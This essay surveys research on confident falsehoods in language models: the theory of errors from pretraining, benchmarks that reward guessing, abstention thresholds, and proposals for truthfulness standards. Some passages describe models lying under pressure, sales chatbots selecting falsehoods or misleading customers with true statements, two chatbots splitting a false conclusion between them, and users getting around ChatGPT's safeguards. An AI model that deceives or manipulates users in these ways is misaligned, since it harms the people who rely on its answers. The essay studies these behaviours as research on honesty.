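# Reducing confident falsehoods in language models: when it matters most and when it may be premature

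## What confident falsehoods are and why models produce them

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They produce much correct information, but also false statements in the same assured tone, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper published in *Nature*. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said the letters have several meanings, and that one of the most common is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".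 All three expansions were wrong. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters, as a reliable human assistant would have done.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, or confident falsehood, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question set for measuring hallucination, annotators mark a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model expresses no doubt about it, and as an ordinary error otherwise. A phrase such as "many people believe" does not count as doubt.

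A model abstains when it declines to answer, says "I don't know" or asks for more information. Its accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, so an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. She can be calibrated without being well informed, by forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Similarly, a model can recognize its limits without having much other knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no knowledge of the language can simply abstain, but a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

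Hallucinating is different from lying, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. To test for lying, the researchers asked each model a factual question under pressure to answer falsely, asked the same question neutrally several times to establish what the model "believes", and compared the answers. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Improving a model's knowledge therefore reduces errors from ignorance but does not obviously reduce lying.

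Researchers disagree on whether errors that a model copies from its training text or from web pages count as hallucinations. *TruthfulQA* (2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for popular misconceptions that a model repeats because people often write them down. A system can also repeat false claims from web pages it reads while answering. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count a false statement as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. Its example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, which is out of date but consistent with its training data.

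Readers cannot see this distinction, and a confident false statement does the same damage whatever its origin. But the origin affects which remedy will work. If a falsehood appears many times in a model's training text, the model has grounds for confidence in it, so teaching the model to abstain when unsure will not help much. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) traced false statements from an earlier generation of models back to large bodies of training text. When the models recommended software packages that do not exist, the names often already appeared in that text.

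In an older sense, "hallucination" means output that departs from its source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this use from machine translation, where the word described output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them, the summary departs from its source and is also false. But an answer can contradict its source and still be true. Given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a model might answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization may count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge will not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a hallucination rate should first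 say which source of truth the model had to match. This is good advice, since a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little without that information.

### How next-word training produces them

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist because of post-training.

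Pretraining text isn't labeled as true or false. The model learns from fluent writing which continuations are probable. This works well for spelling and matching parentheses, which follow rules, and errors in them disappear as models grow. But a birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. OpenAI compares this to sorting pet photographs, where a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program, however advanced, can learn to determine a pet's birthday from its picture.

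The theorem behind this intuition links writing true statements to an apparently easier task, recognizing them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and some false (E). Make up a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones drawn at random. The language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

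error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, the model could improve its training score by scaling all those probabilities up or down together, so training would not yet have converged. That leaves the first term, which means that a calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model's probabilities are very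 different from those of the training text, so its δ is large.

For facts that follow no pattern, how badly a model does on the quiz depends on how many of them the training text left out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once. If one of these is set aside, the rest of the text doesn't contain it, just as the whole text doesn't contain a missing fact. The share of facts that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact to come up is one the text never contained. A model has no basis for answering a question about such a fact. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) makes this exact by treating a missing birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, since nothing in the training data depends on it.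 Any date the model favours then has one chance in 365 of being right.

Hence the best-known consequence of the theory: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The "about" covers several corrections. With s for the share of once-seen facts and N for the number of training examples, the full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

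hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the number of examples. With a million examples, it is almost 12 points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to less than 8%. With a billion, it is half a point, and the guaranteed rate is close to 19%. Both rates are before subtracting δ. However, some calibrated model always exists whose error rate is hardly above s, so calibration alone does not force a much higher rate.

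The bound is a lower limit on errors from one source. It doesn't predict errors about national capitals, which all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get those wrong. But books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, and models are still notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Ravichander and colleagues found the same sort of failure when models gave false educational histories for US senators, although the correct information was often in the training data. Models also miscount letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks of several letters,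 which works well for writing sentences but not for counting characters.

Experiments give some support to the once-seen-fact bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which choose each word from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, and varied how many facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The slope is half what the 20% example suggests. The theory permits this because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned small modern networks on invented biographies. In one of these, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little change in accuracy. Worsening calibration can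 therefore reduce falsehoods, as the formula implies. The models were small and the facts tidy, and the paper was reviewed by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who helped develop the theory, so it is a useful but not wholly independent check.

The bound applies only to pretrained models, before later training trains them to abstain, so it does not show that the chatbots people use must hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The model would have to lose the calibration that pretraining produced and output "I don't know" where its training text would have given a date.

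### Why testing rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models would abstain more often if tests didn't reward guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a random date still earns 1/365 of a point on average. To maximize its score, a model should therefore guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If wrong answers were penalized, abstaining could score better than guessing when the model is unsure.

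OpenAI's own results show how misleading accuracy, the usual score, can be. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI reports 75% and 26% as the hallucination rates. Other tests divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including abstentions, which would give rates of 99% and 33%. Hallucination rates from different tests are therefore seldom comparable.

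Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring is in ten benchmarks that featured in influential leaderboards or had become leaderboards themselves, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so a bluff may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". The ten are a small sample out of hundreds of benchmarks, and some of the others do reward abstention, but these ten were the ones that developers advertised.

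The same paper also tests a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy for every model. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, and Claude's from 37% to 34%.

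This establishes the incentive, but it is less clear how strongly it affects developers, since the experiment did not train any model and OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy. Better scoring also has a limit, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a model that abstains avoids a falsehood but still lacks the knowledge it needed. They imagine an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, whose picture of a web page is missing the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent will report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form will remain unsent.

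People who accept all of this still disagree about how urgent the problem is. Some want developers to hold models to a standard of truthfulness in every use now, before the public gets used to systems that make things up. Others would start with uses such as medicine and law, where believing a false answer can cause serious harm, and tolerate more guessing elsewhere. A third group thinks it is premature to demand an expert's reliability from a young technology. For now, they would compare the technology with the help people could actually get without it, and raise the standard as it matures. A fourth group wants developers to fix more dangerous faults first, such as deliberate deception by a capable model.

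## How the cost of an error decides when a model should answer

How urgent it is to reduce confident falsehoods depends partly on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A scoring rule can make this comparison exact by giving a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. If L is 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones.

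### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that the model's best answer has probability p of being right. If the model gives that answer, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever this expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. When L is 0, t is also 0, which is why tests that score only accuracy reward any guess with some chance of being right. As L grows, t approaches 100% but never reaches it. Thresholds of 90%, 99% and 99.9% correspond to penalties of 9, 99 and 999. Someone who wants a model never to risk an error is therefore asking for a penalty infinitely larger than the reward for a right answer.

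The rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper "On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff" dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs reduces errors but leaves more inputs unclassified. Chow set the cutoff for rejection by the relative costs of errors and rejections.

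The table shows what a model that is 60% sure of an answer should do at four penalties, with an example of a use where each might apply. The uses are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these penalties.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score if it answers | Better choice | Plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer | A crossword clue, where the crossing letters expose a bad guess |
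| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer | A practice question before an exam |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain | A sales figure for a report to colleagues |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain | The deadline for a tax return |

The model has the same knowledge in the first and last rows, and only the penalty for a wrong answer has changed. Even with a penalty of 9, a model that is 91% sure should still answer, and it will be wrong about one time in eleven. Most people would want a far higher penalty for a question about the dose of a dangerous drug.

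### Stating the penalty in the question

Some tests already subtract points for wrong answers, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring along with the question. For example, the prompt might state that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Their experiment used an equivalent version where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, −L and 0, where L = t/(1 − t). They consider this version easier to understand because, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to guess only when more than 75% sure.

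If the penalty for errors is hidden, no imperfect model can be best for every purpose, because a model that answers more readily does better only when errors do little harm. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at all penalties by adjusting how often it abstains. The penalty in a test then doesn't have to match any real harm, and even a random one is fair to every model. OpenAI's earlier version of the paper calls a penalty based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

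Kalai and colleagues tried this on the same four models as before, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They ran each model alone and with the check that compares its two answers. With a stated penalty of 0 there is no reason to abstain, so in that condition the model instead picked the better of its two answers. These are Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5, in average points per question:

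| Penalty (L) | Penalty stated in the question? | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | No | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers. In the third row, the same answers from GPT-5 alone score 0.05, because its wrong answers (about 44% of the total) nearly cancel its right ones (49%). Adding the check raises the score to 0.28, while stating the penalty without the check raises it to 0.18.

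When the penalty was stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at all four penalties, so a developer who ranked systems this way would have a reason to adopt it. The improvement at a penalty of 0 is small and comes from a different procedure, picking an answer instead of abstaining. The advantage of an open rubric is that it makes this switch possible, since a system can only switch procedures if it has been told how errors count.

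Stating a penalty of 0 also reverses the accuracy ranking of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. In Kalai and colleagues' run, o4-mini led by 20.6% to 16.0% when the prompt did not mention a penalty. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its earlier low accuracy was therefore partly a result of caution, which disappeared when wrong answers carried no penalty.

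At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions included the penalty. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In all comparisons except one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The scores show that the models were bad at deciding when to abstain, but they are weak evidence of how the models would do on ordinary questions, because SimpleQA consists of hard questions about obscure facts.

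### Whether models act on a stated penalty

To follow the rule, a model must accurately estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. In experiments, models have had trouble with both steps.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and asked models for both an answer and their confidence in it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the models kept answering almost every question. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%, its decisions about whether to answer followed the rule, given its stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

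The researchers then applied the formula themselves to each model's stated confidence and discarded the answers below the threshold. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used. But all ten still scored below zero, because they often stated high confidence in wrong answers. If a model's stated confidence is too high, a developer can apply the formula perfectly and still do worse than a system that always abstains.

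Moon separated the two steps more directly, using 12 versions of small open models. Each model was given a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the threshold. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models had responded to being offered a particular reply, but a developer who saw only the increase could mistake it for sensitivity to risk. The result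 may not carry over to the best current systems, because these models were small and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did react to the threshold. Still, it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is taking the consequences of an error into account.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appeared only in the prompt, but training helped. The researchers trained models with the scoring rule as the reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss for a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, training with different penalties produced models suited to different levels of risk. So far, models trained for one fixed penalty outperform a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty it is given. For now, a company that wants a bold brainstorming assistant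 and a cautious medical one may do better to train them separately than to tell one model how costly an error would be.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program, a selector, to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They compared the selector with a filter based on the model's own confidence, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On trivia questions like those used in training, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On a different set of questions it still beat the filter, but it scored lower than always abstaining would have. Moon found a similar weakness when he adjusted a model's confidence on one question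 set and applied the adjustment to another. A threshold that works on a developer's test questions may fail on the questions that users ask.

### What the rule leaves out

The basic rule treats abstention as free, but a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, and the company may lose the user. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, add a cost C for refusing a question that the model had enough information to answer. Abstaining then scores −C instead of 0, and the threshold falls to

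t = (L − C)/(1 + L).

With an error penalty of 3 and a refusal penalty of 2, the threshold is 25% instead of 75%. The model that was 60% sure should now answer, since an expected loss of 0.6 points is better than a certain loss of 2. With an error penalty of 9, the same refusal penalty lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%. So people who agree about how harmful an error is can disagree about how much a model should guess, if they disagree about how valuable an uncertain answer is to someone with no better source.

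The prompt also seldom shows how much harm a wrong answer would do. Users rarely say how confident the model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and people may use the answer to the same question in very different ways. The topic sometimes helps, since an invented expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. Even then, giving every wrong answer to a question the same penalty is too crude, because overstating the elevator's limit endangers passengers, while understating it mostly causes inconvenience.

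Lei and colleagues tested whether models can use such clues. They assembled 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal or a clarification because they lacked information or rested on a false premise. Language models acting as judges compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones on which a failure would do the most and the least harm. The researchers used these choices to calculate a separate error penalty for each question. An algebra slip in a practice problem, for example, should carry a much smaller penalty than a wrong drug dose. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the judges' ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (correlation of 0.71).

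Four models then answered the questions with no extra instruction, with a simple hint about refusing, or with an instruction to assess the risk of each question first. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and took the different penalties into account. The hint raised Qwen3.7 Plus's score from 0.66 to 0.77, but the risk instruction left it almost unchanged at 0.67. The hint worked better than the risk instruction for three of the four models. Asking a model to work out the stakes is therefore not yet a dependable substitute for stating them. However, the test favors cautious models, since half of its questions call for a refusal. Its penalties also come from judgments about harm, not records of actual harm.

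Another omission is what happens after the model answers. An error does less harm if the user catches it than if the user acts on it. A consultant's 2025 post, *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, recommends judging a task by how serious an error would be and how much effort it takes to check for one. The worst combination is a serious error that is hard to detect. Image generation is usually low on both measures, because a glance shows whether a picture will do. For code, they depend on the user and the task. An experienced programmer can fairly easily find the mistakes in code that she could have written herself, but someone who can't program should not generate code for a safety-critical system.

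Checking can be added to the formula. Suppose the user checks every answer, catches a share q of the errors before they do any harm, and spends effort worth c points on each check. The penalty for an error shrinks to (1 − q)L, but every answer now costs c, so the threshold becomes

t = ((1 − q)L + c)/(1 + (1 − q)L).

With a penalty of 9 and a user who catches 90% of errors, the threshold for answering falls from 90% to about 47% if checking takes no effort. Deducting 0.2 points for each check raises it to about 58%, so the model that is 60% sure is just sure enough to answer. Deducting 0.8 points raises it to almost 90%, so checking makes hardly any difference. The same model can therefore reasonably guess more for an expert who can spot a mistake at a glance than for a beginner who would need an hour in a library.

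This discount applies only if people actually check, and checking is harder with language models because their errors tend to be plausible. The consultant gives the example of a model that names Chicago as the capital of Illinois. It would be unlikely to name Seattle, which more readers would notice. Terven and colleagues point out that automatic checks that compare a model's answers with each other can also miss errors, if the model makes them consistently. A popular misconception, for example, may well appear in both answers and pass the check.

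Finally, a wrong answer may hurt someone other than the person who asked. Suppose a building manager asks a chatbot for an elevator's weight limit. If he would lose 1 point from a wrong answer and his tenants would lose 20, a threshold of 50% would suit him, but counting everyone's losses raises it to about 95%. Letting users choose how much a model should guess would solve the problem of unknown stakes only where users bear the consequences themselves. In other cases, someone else has to set the penalty, such as the developer, the business that offers the service or a regulator.

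With these additions, how much guessing is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, who bears it, how easily someone can catch it and what the user would do without an answer. More guessing is acceptable on a crossword than on a prescription. But the threshold applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't determine which uses researchers should work on first. A million harmful errors a day at a penalty of 1 lose a million points, far more than the 99,000 lost to a thousand errors at a penalty of 99. Developers can also limit the harm in the high-penalty use immediately by making the model abstain more, and further research there would then mainly let it answer more questions safely. To set priorities, researchers therefore also need to estimate how often each kind of error occurs and how much research would reduce it.

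## The case for demanding truthfulness early and everywhere

The cost rule requires an estimate of the stakes, which is hard to get because someone has to trace what happened after a reader believed a false statement, and many people never learn that they were misled. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) therefore propose judging the statement itself instead of the harm it causes. They argue that AI systems should meet stricter standards of truthfulness than people do, and that society should set these standards early and raise them as the technology improves.

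They want the standard to vary by use. Users may need a higher standard from a chatbot that gives legal information than from one that recommends TV shows. But they suggest that some minimum standard could apply very widely, for example to all commercial uses.

Evans and colleagues worried mainly about GPT-3's successors, whose statements might be selected for a purpose such as closing a sale. GPT-3 itself, OpenAI's leading model in 2021, was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. A person can write one article for a million readers, but a chatbot can talk with each of them individually and tell falsehoods only to the customers who know too little to notice.

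### What makes a falsehood negligent

Whether a statement is a lie normally depends on what the speaker believes. But it is often unclear whether an AI system believes anything, so Evans and colleagues redefine an AI "lie" as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They most want to prevent these lies, but they don't base the standard on them because an evaluator would then have to establish why a system made a statement.

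They also considered requiring only honesty. They define three properties, which apply to every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs must also be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. Enforcing honesty alone could encourage false beliefs. If training rewards both honesty and a misleading sales pitch, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the pitch. Honesty is also hard to define for a system with many parts. Similarly, a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false.

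Their proposed standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard refers to likelihood because evaluators often don't know the truth either and can only judge how likely a statement is to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. A system isn't negligent if it had good reason to believe its answer. However, a developer can't use this to excuse an unusually weak system, because the comparison is with what AI systems of the time can do.

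Evans and colleagues describe a chatbot that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales chatbots would describe the same hats more accurately or say that they don't know. A standard based on such comparisons rises automatically as other systems improve, but it fails when all the systems share a fault. The three chatbots asked about "PGGB" all invented an expansion, so comparing them with each other would have found none of them negligent. For such cases, the evaluators could train their own AI systems as a benchmark. The evaluators and the benchmark would each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold.

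To keep a large number of half-truths from outweighing an outright lie, Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how bad a statement is by

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a higher value of a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. If a is 1, two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 are as bad as one complete falsehood. If a is 4, it takes sixteen of them. The worst falsehoods are also the easiest to agree on, and a system can avoid them without knowing everything, since it can abstain or express doubt.

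### Why AI might face stricter rules than people

Several things that discourage people from lying don't work well on chatbots. Laws against falsehoods often require an intention to deceive, and a company can plausibly call its chatbot's falsehood an accident even when the company benefits from it. Social disapproval works because people care about their reputations, but a chatbot has no reputation to protect. A chatbot can also carry out a large deception without the accomplices a person would usually need, any of whom might expose it.

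High standards of truthfulness may also be less burdensome for AI than for people. Even expert witnesses with extensive training make careless false statements, but AI may eventually do better. A company can record and check everything its chatbot tells customers, whereas few people would accept such surveillance of their own speech. And a ban on lying burdens a chatbot less than a person, who may need to lie to protect her privacy.

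*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, already includes standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many views of human ethics. Those views allow white lies, such as pretending to love a gift. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the document, supports the stricter standard and adds that "you have to go all the way here." However, a model could meet this standard of honesty and still be wrong.

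At first, Evans and colleagues would set standards low enough that companies can still afford to use AI for most purposes. But where a falsehood could do great harm, they would set a minimum that doesn't depend on what AI can currently do, even if it keeps AI out of those uses for a while. On the most dangerous uses, they therefore agree with people who would put high stakes first, but they also want some standard for the other uses now.

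Evans and colleagues doubt that competition will produce truthful AI without truthfulness standards, even though customers presumably want it. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice, and truthful AI also benefits people other than the buyer. The researchers compare this to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would rather deal with honest companies. Competition can still help, however, since OpenAI released the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini without any law requiring it.

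The case for acting early rests on two claims about politics. The first is that few powerful companies had an interest in the rules for chatbots in 2021, so there would be little resistance. This is out of date, because large companies now earn money from chatbots and have a lot to lose from strict rules. The second is that early rules tend to last, which is still a reason to act before current practices become harder to change.

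Early rules could also be bad and long-lasting. Evans and colleagues fear that a government or company could take control of the body that decides what is true and use it for censorship. To reduce this risk, they would let a system express almost any view with suitable caveats. For example, it could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost all scientists disagree. This lets a system express unpopular opinions, but somebody must still decide which statements need a caveat, and partisans often disagree about whether a question is open.

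### Misleading people with true statements

A more basic objection is that a system can mislead people without stating any falsehoods. A chatbot selling used cars could praise a car's mileage and leave out its history of brake failures. It could say it has "no idea" whether a rumor about a competitor is true, when it has good evidence against the rumor. Two chatbots could each supply half of a false conclusion, so that neither states it.

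Evans and colleagues would like AI to be "broadly" truthful, which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they consider this too vague to enforce. As a partial solution, they propose asking the AI follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. The car buyer could ask, "Would I change my mind about this car if I researched it for a day?" She could also ask whether a well-known independent auditor would find the conversation misleading. If the auditor has a public record of past judgments, a false answer to that question would itself be a negligent falsehood. A refusal to answer would make her suspicious.

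This protects only people who ask, and a system that knows its users well may be able to predict who won't. Critics of the proposal also argue that banning falsehoods could redirect manipulation instead of reducing it. They compare the ban to forbidding a very strong chess program to checkmate with its queen, since an ordinary player would still lose. A system trained to persuade might likewise rely more on the methods the standard allows, and its certificate of truthfulness could make customers less suspicious of those methods.

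The objection is strong where a system has something to gain from misleading people, as a sales chatbot does, but weaker against efforts to reduce ordinary hallucinations. A model that invents a book title usually gains nothing when the reader believes it, so there is little reason to expect that training it to stop inventing titles would make it mislead in subtler ways.

Users can trust a more accurate model too much, just as they can a less accurate one. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches 90% of the errors, so one gets through. A new version gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong, but the user now trusts it more and catches only half of its errors, so one still gets through. She saves time on checking but is no safer. Evans and colleagues accept that higher standards could occasionally lead to large harms in this way. They still expect total harm to fall, and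 they recommend extra checks when the stakes are high.

### Practice for more powerful systems

Another argument for starting early is that working on today's models is good practice for working on more dangerous ones. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) proposes building truthful language models to prepare for the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. This problem could become critical with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Hilton was then working at OpenAI, where his research included WebGPT, an early model that looked up information on the web and cited references.

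Making a language model truthful is similar in structure to aligning an AGI. A truthful model has to be about as useful as its competitors, just as an aligned AGI would have to be. The model's failures must be rare, even when people try to provoke them or ask about things unlike its training examples. Developers can't simply reward the answers that human raters like, because raters can approve a false answer that sounds convincing. They may eventually need AI to help judge the answers, for example by having models criticize each other. Getting any of this wrong is much less serious with a chatbot than it would be with an AGI.

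Hilton focuses on negligent falsehoods because the model could have avoided them. He regards them as clear alignment failures, while other falsehoods may only reflect a lack of ability. Some researchers dispute whether hallucinations are an alignment problem.

His goal for the following few years was a text assistant that would express doubt about uncertain claims without hedging obvious ones. He gave two rough targets for the claims it didn't hedge:

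- In ordinary use, 99.9% of them are not negligent falsehoods.
- 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system fail to get a negligent falsehood out of it in 10 back-and-forth messages.

The first target is less strict than an accuracy of 99.9%, since it ignores mistakes that no AI system of the time could feasibly have recognized. If a typical answer contains 20 unhedged claims, the target still allows a negligent falsehood in one answer in 50. Evans and colleagues note that evaluators need at least several thousand test inputs to estimate a failure rate of one in a thousand. The second target allows one researcher in ten to succeed in tripping up the system, so a chatbot with millions of users could meet it and still fail often for people who tried to do the same.

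Hilton expected that reaching these targets would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights. He thought that projects designed to test a particular alignment method might well be more valuable at the time, and he recommended a mixture of both.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led to a more worrying version of the argument. OpenAI had tried hard to prevent false, offensive and dangerous answers, mainly by training the model on human judgments of its replies, but users quickly found ways around this. A leading company's best method had failed on a problem it badly wanted to solve. An embarrassing chatbot answer may do little damage, but nobody had a better method ready for the far more capable systems that might one day run vital infrastructure.

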